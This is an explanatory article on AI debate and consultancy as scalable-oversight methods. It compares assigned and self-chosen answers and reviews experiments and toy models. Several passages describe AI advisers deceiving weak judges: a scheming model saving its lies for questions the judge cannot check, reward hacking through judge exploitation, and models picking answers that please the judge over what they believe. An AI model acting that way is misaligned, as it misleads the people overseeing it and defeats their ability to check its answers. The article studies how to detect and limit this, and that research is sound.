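# Assigned or self-chosen answers in AI debate

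## How a debater comes to defend an answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people checking them. Two models argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which one won. The verdict can be used to settle the question and as a reward for training the models. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback on work that the overseer could not check unaided.

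The experimenter can assign each model an answer to defend, which may be wrong, or let the model choose the answer it prefers. Published designs use both methods and several in between. The choice affects what the judge hears and what the training reinforces.

### Why a weak judge might learn something

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with a question about where to go on holiday, debated by two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice recommends Alaska. A judge who hears only that answer cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could never have ranked every destination and might not have thought of the passport, but can assess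 the one point still in dispute, whether the passport will arrive in time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that an equally capable opponent discourages a debater from claiming anything the opponent can convincingly refute. This helps only if the best way to win is to inform the judge, rather than to confuse the judge or drag out the debate. Irving and colleagues state this condition as the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

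With ideal players, the gain can be very large. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice must then split that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of 2^n numbers takes about n rounds.

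The general result is stated in terms of complexity theory. H stands for whatever the judge can compute quickly. A judge working alone answers questions of the form H(q). A judge who checks evidence x from one model can answer ∃x H(q, x), meaning "is there some x that passes the check?", and this is the class NP. With an opponent who may reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "is there some x that passes the check whatever the reply?" If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The result assumes optimal play, which no real training run reaches, and a human judge is not a polynomial-time algorithm.

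### How the verdict becomes a reward

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes about the simplest setup. A single model writes one argument for answer A and another for answer B. A judge model reads both and gives each answer a score (a logit, the raw number that is converted into a probability). The reward for A's argument is A's score minus B's, and the reward for B's argument is the negative of that. If the scores are 2 and 0.5, the rewards are +1.5 and −1.5. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to write more text like the winning argument and less like the losing one. This is self-play training, since the same model writes both sides, much as Go programs became strong by playing against themselves.

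Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, score the debaters by counting the judge's votes. They sample the judge eight times, and if six votes go to the model that proposed a solution, that model receives 0.75 and its critic 0.25.

Both formulas reward a model for winning the judge's approval, and neither includes a term for whether its answer is true. A model can win approval by being right or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The second method, called judge exploitation, is a form of reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

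### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, both agents see the question and each states its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent wins and the other loses, even when they agree on the answer. After training, the user can take an agent's stated answer without running a debate, because the purpose of the training was to produce that answer.

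In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, each agent is free to choose what it defends. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they explain that nobody knows in advance what fooling a human would consist of, and that rewarding an agent for fooling people would explicitly train it to deceive. They hoped that play would settle into both agents telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but saw a danger that, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent, so only one agent can win.

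The paper's one machine-learning experiment did not follow that rule. Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest. Only the players saw the image, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time to the judge, a small neural network, for a total of four or six, and could not misreport a pixel. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from random nonzero pixels, but got only 48.2% right with four pixels and 59.4% with six. A search program chose the players' pixels, rather than a trained debater, and tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

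They ran the game in two forms:

- With commitment, the liar named its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The experimenters replayed each image with all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of the nine succeeded.
- Without commitment, the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted for the liar, who could therefore let the pixels already on the table decide which lie to pursue.

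Having to commit to a lie in advance made the liar less likely to win. With four pixels, the honest player won 85.2% of the time against a committed liar and 59.7% against an uncommitted one, a difference of about 25 points. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% and 74.4% of the time, a difference of about 14 points. These figures are averages over who moved first. An honest player who opened the four-pixel game against an uncommitted liar won only 51.0% of the time. The committed liar's successful lies were concentrated in a few pairs of similar-looking digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

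This 2018 result is about pixels, and it provides little evidence about how language models behave. The players could not fake evidence, had no views of their own, and could not choose which side to take. But the result does show, with unusually clear numbers, why a debate should commit each side to an answer before the arguing starts.

The same paper proposed a version for people, in which two humans who can see a photograph argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random in this version, since two people might both prefer to be honest, which would leave nothing to test. Assigned sides entered the field as a tool for experiments, and the paper's training proposal did not use them.

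### From open answers to two fixed options

Experiments in natural language made it standard to assign debaters their answers. Most of the early ones used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long passages, and kept the passage from the judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the text write one case for a preselected correct answer and another for a preselected incorrect one. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Neither format helped judges answer the questions. Michael and colleagues then recruited experienced debaters, many from New York University's debate team, and randomly assigned them to two possible answers, one of them correct.

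Radhakrishnan's update turned the practice into a research programme. It quotes a joint Anthropic and New York University agenda whose first defining feature is that two debaters argue over a question with two possible answers, each trying to get the judge to choose "their assigned answer". For the experiments, he cut QuALITY's four options to two. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put language models on both sides of such questions. They noted in a footnote that their form of debate takes inspiration from the 2018 paper "but is operationalised differently".

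Assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one appeals to experimenters because they can easily score the judge against an answer key, and a judge who guesses is right half the time. But it also changes where the final answer comes from. In the 2018 game, the trained agent states it. When the experimenter assigns both answers, the debaters' positions give no evidence about which answer is right, so the final answer has to come from the judge.

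### Six designs

Michael and colleagues first used consultancy as a baseline to measure what the opponent contributes to debate. A single expert argues to the judge for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being correct. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) changed one step by letting the expert choose which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced open debate, in which the protagonist defends the answer it prefers and the antagonist defends the opposite one.

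Proposer-critic debate has no prepared options. One model generates an answer and defends it, and a second model, the critic, comments on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have the critic argue that the answer is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree.

| Design | Who picks the first answer? | Must anyone oppose it? | Does the rule ever force someone to defend a falsehood? |
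|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate | The experimenter, who picks both answers | Yes, the other debater | Yes, one of the two debaters on every question |
| Consultancy | The experimenter | No, there is no opponent | Yes, the consultant in half of the sessions |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | No, there is no opponent | No |
| Open debate | The protagonist | Yes, the antagonist | Yes, the antagonist whenever the protagonist is right |
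| Proposer-critic debate, forced critic | The proposer | Yes, the critic | Yes, the critic whenever the proposer is right |
| Proposer-critic debate, free critic | The proposer | No, the critic may agree | No |

The last column shows only whether the setup forces the AI to argue for something false. An open consultant can still do so by mistake or because it predicts that the falsehood will be well received.

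Some published versions also match their row of the table only loosely. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned runs for the open protocols, so no model chose a side with a judge in mind. They asked the model each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched its reply. For open debate, they labelled the debater whose answer matched the reply as the protagonist.

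Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the forced critic in 2026. One told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and the other told it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. Under both prompts, the critic's reward was the share of the votes that the proposer did not receive. A critic that follows the second prompt and confirms a correct solution therefore lowers its own reward. In Elasky and colleagues' setup, by contrast, the proposer and critic can both win or both lose.

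In the 2018 game, both agents choose their own answers, so the game fits none of the six rows. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not study debates in which both sides choose freely and may choose the same answer, leaving them to future work.

### Correct, believed and winning answers

Saying that a model defends "its own" answer is ambiguous. For example, a model might be asked whether Rome or New York is further north. The correct answer is Rome, at about 41.9 degrees north compared with 40.7 for New York, but someone judging by the cities' winters would say New York.

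A model that knows the latitudes believes that Rome is farther north than New York. If it must persuade a judge who goes by the winters, it may still expect to do better with New York, which is neither correct nor what it believes. A model that wrongly believes New York is farther north can argue for it sincerely before the same judge, defending a falsehood without lying. If a different judge already leans towards Rome, the correct answer may be the winning one, and the mistaken model would defend it against its own belief. An assigned answer need not match the correct answer, the model's belief or the answer it expects to win with, since the experimenter can assign Rome to a model that thinks Rome is wrong.

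In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier experiments for treating the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. A debater is lying only if it believes its claim is false. One that sincerely believes the wrong answer might argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one, in which case the supposed disadvantage of lying would not help the judge.

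Carro and colleagues defined a language model's belief as the answer it gave most often when asked the same question five times. They started with 300 contestable questions, then reworded them and dropped every one on which any of their four models changed its answer, which left 145. They admit that this method is relatively weak, and it can only show that a model answers consistently when nothing is at stake. But when they described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's and asked which side it would like to defend, the models often chose the judge's side.

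A debater that chooses its own answer may pick the one it believes or the one it thinks will win, depending on how the choice is made. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues asked the model directly, which gave them something close to its belief. Roger's open consultant is trained on the judge's approval, so it learns to pick whichever answer it can make most convincing. He relies on the truth usually being easier to argue for. A researcher who had run consultancy experiments replied under his post that debate training should work the same way, with the model choosing the answer it thinks will most convince the judge. Roger later commented on the Alignment Forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that his main open question was whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible still does best by arguing for the side it believes. He thought that answering this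 would probably require fine-tuning models.

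## The case for assigning answers

An experimenter who assigns the answers does not need to know whether a model would have picked the answer it believes or the one it expects to win with. The model defends the answer it is given, and the experiment measures how well the judge can tell a true answer from a false one when a model may argue hard for either. Researchers who assign answers justify the practice mainly as a method of measurement, although some of their reasons also concern models that nobody can trust.

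### Enough wrong answers to learn from

A capable model that chooses its own answers gives the judge few errors to catch. When Kenton and colleagues put questions directly to Gemini Pro 1.5 in their 2024 study, it picked the correct option 88% of the time on the tasks that came with an article to read. With 128 questions per task, a model choosing its own answers at that accuracy would defend about 15 wrong ones per task, too few for a firm estimate of how often a judge catches them. Kenton and colleagues instead had the consultant argue for both answers to every question, in separate sessions, which gave them 128 defences of a wrong answer per task and as many of a right one.

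Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias* that random assignment gives an experiment the same statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) whether the model is right or wrong. This matters because oversight exists for the cases where the model is wrong, and those cases become rarer as models improve.

The extra errors differ somewhat from the ones a model would make by itself, though, because a model tends to choose wrongly on hard questions, whereas random assignment puts wrong answers on easy questions too. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against the wrong answers a consultant would have chosen than against assigned ones, and they suspect this difference in difficulty is why. An experiment with assigned answers may therefore overstate how often a judge would catch a model's own mistakes.

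### What a trusting judge would score

Suppose a judge always accepts the adviser's answer. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge also scores 90%, without checking anything. If the experimenter makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, the same judge scores 50%.

More generally, let p be the share of questions on which the adviser is right. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. With two options per question, the judge's accuracy is

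p × a + (1 − p) × b

An always-trusting judge has a = 100% and b = 0, so the formula reduces to p. The last row of the table below uses rates close to those of the human judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Score if the adviser is right 50% of the time | Score if the adviser is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the adviser | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
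| Never trusts the adviser | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Can partly tell right from wrong | 88% | 60% | 74% | 85% |

With an adviser who is right half the time, a judge can only beat 50% by accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Blanket trust and blanket suspicion both earn nothing. With the 90% adviser, the trusting judge outscores the one who catches 60% of the errors, and a researcher looking only at total accuracy would prefer the judge who catches none. (The table assumes that the judge behaves the same way with both advisers. A real judge who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more.)

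In a reply to *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave the example of a lone adviser allowed to be right 90% of the time. A judge could match that accuracy by always deferring to the adviser, so the comparison would credit consultancy with accuracy that came from the model rather than from supervision. Judges can't do this in a debate between two assigned answers, because the debaters disagree. The researcher added that if the starting odds differed between the two methods, human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated, which means being as confident as their accuracy justifies.

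Deference may already have inflated some published results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model outscored both people alone and the model alone. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word. That would raise the team's score without much oversight, even if nobody ever caught the model in a mistake. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations.

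Their own preliminary experiment, with 192 participants, found the opposite. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who talked to it scored 69%, less than they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who also read one argument for each side scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

### A model that wants to mislead

Michael and colleagues give a second reason for making the consultant wrong half the time. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and the training rewards outputs like the ones they preferred. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy deliberately imitates that situation by having the expert argue for a false answer in half of the sessions. Michael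 and colleagues call it a "worst-case variant" of RLHF and acknowledge that a real RLHF model may well be right more than half the time.

A more direct worry is that an untrusted model that conceals its aims and knows more than the judge can, if it picks its own answers, save its lies for the questions on which the judge is least likely to notice. Akbir Khan, who has run both debate and consultancy experiments, pressed this point in a comment under Roger's post. He argued that a lone adviser could make equally plausible cases that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either. Khan thinks debate helps mainly because the judge has to compare the two cases.

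On a question where the false answer sounds at least as convincing as the true one, a scheming adviser who can choose its answer will mislead the judge every time, while an adviser assigned an answer at random will do so only half the time. Roger accepts this in his post but notes that anyone who knew the judge was so easily misled on a question could toss a coin instead of consulting the adviser.

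In a consultancy, random assignment protects the judge no better than a coin flip would. An assigned debate protects the judge better, because the true answer always has an advocate and neither model can stop the other from presenting its case. This works only if the true answer is one of the two options, which an experimenter with an answer key can ensure but someone with an open question cannot.

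### The early experiments

The first clear success for assigned debate used people as the experts. Michael and colleagues had their 19 participants argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. A consultant got twice as much space, so the judge received the same amount of text per round as in a debate.

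After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50–50 would score −1, and confident mistakes lowered the score far more than hesitant ones.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4. Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Although consultancy judges were usually right, they would on average have scored better by declaring 50–50 at the start. They lost points for being too confident when they were wrong and for using additional rounds.

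Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Given the overall accuracy of 74%, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right, if the sessions split evenly. The rates in the table come from this calculation. Michael and colleagues also read through the sessions in which judges made mistakes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. They expect the first problem to get worse and the second to improve with more skilled experts, although they note that dishonest debaters would also become more skilled.

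The 10-point difference is not overwhelming evidence (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It lied so badly that it gave itself away, perhaps partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. This weakens the claim that consultancy simulates a worst case, because a model told to defend a falsehood is a dangerous adviser only if it does so well.

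Khan and colleagues dealt with this by making their models more persuasive. They used the same kind of story and paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words. The consultant defended each answer in turn.

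| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The language-model judge in a consultancy scored only four points higher than it would have by always trusting the consultant. Its accuracy fell further as the consultants became more persuasive. By the formula above, a consultant who wins every session leaves judge accuracy at exactly 50%, because the judge accepts every right answer and every wrong one. In debates, by contrast, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

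Both studies relied on a judge who could not read the story, so debate could help just by showing the judge useful quotations. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held across nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the expert and four models as judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three tasks, only the experts could see an article. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge saw everything the experts saw. The last task combined text with images.

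Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Against a judge who simply answered the question alone, the results were much less impressive:

- On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Letting the judge read the article worked better still.
- On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.
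- On the image task, debate made no significant difference.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. If debate works because each side has to answer the other, the later rounds should matter. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mildly bad sign and suggest that trained debaters might make better use of the extra rounds.

The models in all three studies are now several generations old, and those used in the comparisons above were not trained on the judge's verdicts.

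### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Kenton and colleagues themselves say that consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant is wrong half the time. People wouldn't choose an adviser who has been made to argue for the wrong answer on half the questions, so beating one is weak evidence that a method would beat an ordinary adviser. Roger makes the same complaint and argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead.

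In Khan and colleagues' study, a language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, compared with 76% for one that had to rely on a debate between GPT-4-Turbo debaters, which could also read the story. A user who was confident that GPT-4-Turbo was trying to answer correctly would probably have done better to ask it directly than to hold a debate.

The researcher who replied to Roger agreed that nobody should use 50–50 consultancy to answer questions, and said this had never been the intention, "speaking at least for myself". The experiments were meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each kind of supervision, and differences are easiest to see when the judge starts with as little information as possible. The researcher also expected the debate programme to move towards models that pick their own answers once training began. Even then, supervisors might concentrate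 on cases where the model was likely to be wrong, which would push the odds of it being right back towards 50–50.

Roger was largely persuaded. He accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers studying how to make debate work. But he still thought that researchers asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best available alternative.

This seems to me the right way to divide the question, so the early results support a narrower claim than their headlines suggest. They show that an opponent helps a judge who faces a possible liar, but not that debate is a better way to get answers than asking a good model. Some later summaries keep this qualification. For example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports debate's advantage only for comparisons in which half of the consultant's assigned answers are wrong.

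Assigned answers also leave out the risk that a real supervisor may stop checking an adviser that has usually been right. As Recchia and colleagues point out, a judge who knows that the adviser is wrong half the time has every reason to stay suspicious. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. After a chance to research the answers online, participants were on average more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half the time cannot reveal this misplaced trust.

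### Judges before and after the argument

One way to avoid the weak baseline is to compare each judge's answers before and after seeing the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked each judge to choose between two statements, showed the judge a debate or consultancy about them, and then asked again. The study covered 507 people and more than 75,000 judgments by AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

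The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aviation. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other was that the policy was limited to exploratory research. The model defending the second statement had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge".

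The prompts also forbade the models to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. If the debater on the wrong side gives up, the judge gets the question right without having to work out which debater is wrong, and this inflates the accuracy figure.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Still, this is some evidence that debate helps people even relative to their own earlier answers, and even against a far more capable debater than GPT-4.

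The AI judges did not show the same pattern. The table gives their accuracy when the experimenters had not told them what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes, better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
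| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, worse |

Carro and colleagues think that most of these models already knew the facts from their training data, so they could learn little from a debate, while the debater arguing for the wrong answer had many chances to talk them out of a correct one. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the judge could not have known what happened in the story, so the debaters' quotations were useful.

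Prior knowledge is only part of the explanation. In another version, the experimenters instructed the AI judges to hold a general belief about the topic. The belief was true for half the judges and false for the rest, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points and GPT-4o by seven, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The experimenters told judges to answer from their assigned belief but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may just have been following the first instruction.

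Consultancy did no better with Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested with it. The judge's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, and they found no significant difference in final scores between debate and consultancy, which is a weak baseline.

Carro and colleagues caution that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results show how judges handle an average false claim. A model trying to fool a particular judge would search for the claims that judge is worst at rejecting, much as the uncommitted liar in the 2018 pixel game waited to see which false digit the judge would accept. The same caution applies to every experiment in which someone else picks the falsehood.

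## The case for letting a single adviser choose its answer

In *Open consultancy* (March 2024), Fabien Roger proposed training a model to be as convincing as possible and then letting it choose its own answer, even though it could look for the falsehoods a judge is worst at rejecting. He had in mind a scheming model, one that may be working against its users and knows more than they do. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, a model that has to convince a judge should learn to pick the true ones, whatever its motives.

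### Training the adviser and using it

In *Open consultancy*, ordinary and open consultancy use the same training procedure except for who picks the answer. The adviser writes a justification for one of two answers. A judge reads it and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, and this estimate is the adviser's reward.

After training, a user of ordinary consultancy draws an answer at random, has the adviser justify it, and follows the judge's verdict. In open consultancy, the user asks the adviser which answer it would defend in training and accepts that answer. Nobody has to read a justification or give a verdict, so the judge affects the result only through the rewards it gave during training. The 2018 debate game allows the same shortcut.

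Roger points out that companies already train chatbots in a similar way. RLHF rewards outputs that get high scores from a reward model (a model that stands in for human raters), and when a question needs a justification, a high score is close to a measure of how convincing the output is. One difference is that the reward model may have memorised the right answers to many of the questions, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer yet.

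By contrast, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) still treats ordinary consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. If Roger's comparison is closer, a win over ordinary consultancy is little evidence about whether debate would improve on current practice.

### When the truth is the most convincing answer

Roger's argument compares two ratings. Let c_c be the rating the judge would give to the adviser's best case for the correct answer, and c_i the rating for its best case for the incorrect one. An adviser that predicts both ratings correctly and maximizes its reward picks the answer with the higher rating. Open consultancy therefore produces the correct answer if c_c is greater than c_i.

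Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance, so Roger considers open consultancy at least as robust. To be right every time, ordinary consultancy also needs a judge who knows how convincing a correct answer should be. The invented ratings below show why. The judge in ordinary consultancy accepts any answer rated above 50%, and the adviser in open consultancy picks the higher-rated answer.

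| Rating of the best case for the truth | Rating of the best case for the falsehood | Accuracy of ordinary consultancy | Accuracy of open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | Up to the adviser |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 90% rating when the adviser argues for it, and the false answer 70% when the adviser argues for that instead. In ordinary consultancy, the judge accepts either answer, so it is right only when the random draw assigns the adviser the truth. In open consultancy, a scheming adviser would lose 20 points of reward by defending the falsehood, so training would push it towards the truth. But if the ratings were 60% for the truth and 80% for the falsehood, training would push even an adviser with no wish to deceive anyone towards the falsehood.

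If the adviser predicts the judge perfectly, its accuracy equals the share of questions on which the judge finds the truth more convincing. If that share is 85 out of 100, the adviser will always get the other 15 wrong. More training will not help, because the judge prefers the wrong answers to those questions. No one can tell from the judge's ratings which 15 they are.

This is a stronger premise than the one behind debate. The claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie depends on having an opponent to refute the lie. In their holiday example, a lone adviser who knew the judge's passport would not arrive in time could recommend Bali anyway and never mention passports.

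Roger's evidence for the premise comes from Khan and colleagues, whose language-model judge believed consultants more often when they defended the correct answer. The difference shrank as the consultants chose from more versions of each argument. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so the extra selection mostly improved their deceptive arguments.

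Roger thinks the shrinking gap is partly an effect of the scale. Suppose the judge's rating of the true side rises from 90% to 99% while its rating of the false side rises from 70% to 95%. The gap falls from 20 points to 4. But the true side's odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1, while the false side's rise from about 2.3:1 to 19:1, so the true side's odds go from 3.9 times the false side's to 5.2 times. Roger considers the logarithm of the odds the natural reward to use, and he expected the truth's lead to grow on that scale.

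An average lead for the correct answer is not enough, because the adviser can choose differently on each question. Roger answered that models of that size were probably bad at predicting when the wrong answer would be easier to defend, which would make honesty their best policy on most questions. This argument weakens as models improve, because a more capable adviser, or one with more training against the same judge, should be better at making that prediction.

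He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with an adviser trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY reading questions. He gave a 50% probability that a version in which the adviser reasons aloud before committing to an answer would do the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Why one adviser might beat two debaters

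Roger uses three toy models to argue that open consultancy can beat debate. In the first, the judge's ratings are mostly luck. Arguments for the truth average 51 points and arguments for the falsehood average 49, both with a standard deviation of 10. A judge who compares one argument for each side will prefer the true side only about 56% of the time. An adviser that cannot predict the luck does best by always defending the side with the higher average, so it gives the right answer every time.

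In the second, the judge has a weakness that the adviser doesn't know about. Suppose the judge must rely on quotations but can read only Spanish, and 2% of the texts are in Spanish. The judge is certain of the answer when it can read a quotation that supports the truth, and otherwise it guesses, so in a debate it will be right about 51% of the time. A single adviser can't tell which quotations the judge will understand, so it defends the truth every time in case the judge can read the quotation.

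In both examples, the answers become reliable because training amplifies the judge's slight preference for the truth. The same training would produce reliable errors if the judge slightly preferred falsehoods. Debate also relies on the judge preferring the truth, but open consultancy is riskier if the judge doesn't. If the averages in the first example were reversed, a single debate would still produce the true answer about 44% of the time, but open consultancy would never produce it.

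The third toy model concerns reasoning aloud, or chain of thought. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical statement is true, and only a long calculation can settle it. An adviser told to defend "true" has a reason not to do the calculation in front of the judge, because it might show that the statement is false. An adviser that chooses its own answer can calculate first and then defend the result. The judge may also take open-ended reasoning as a sign of good faith.

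A researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments replied that none of these advantages is specific to consultancy, since debate training should also teach a model to pick the answer most likely to win, which it would defend against the next most likely one. A user could then take the model's answer directly, as in open consultancy, rather than rely on a single verdict that depends partly on luck. Roger said he hadn't really considered debate as a reward signal and agreed that it would have the same benefits.

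His post already described a related idea, "distilled debate", in which the user asks a model to predict the outcome of a debate and treats the prediction as the answer. This avoids the noise in the judge's verdict and keeps most of the benefit of an opponent who points out mistakes. However, the user no longer gets a decision that a person can follow, and the adviser is no longer free to work out its answer openly.

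The two disagreed more about chains of thought. The researcher suggested sampling many chains, seeing which answers they lead to, and using the chains in a debate. Roger thought this would often produce a good case for the right answer but might be a terrible way to produce one for the wrong answer. The debater on the wrong side would need an argument written to fit its conclusion.

The combination Roger prefers shows the judge an open adviser's reasoning alongside the arguments of two debaters, who may also comment on that reasoning. The judge still makes the final decision, so some of the noise comes back. Roger thinks that for some tasks the adviser's reasoning would be so much better as evidence than the debaters' arguments that calling the process a debate would be odd.

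### Trusting the adviser or checking each answer

A user could have a judge read the trained adviser's justification for each answer and then accept or reject the answer, instead of accepting every answer outright. Kenton and colleagues did this in their 2024 study because they were interested in the feedback an adviser would receive during training.

Whether checking helps depends on how often the adviser is right. The judge from the earlier table accepts 88% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, checking lowers accuracy to 85%. If the adviser is right on only 70 questions out of 100, the same judge rejects 18 wrong answers and about 8 right ones, which raises accuracy to 80%. Checking with this judge improves accuracy only when the adviser is right less than about 83% of the time.

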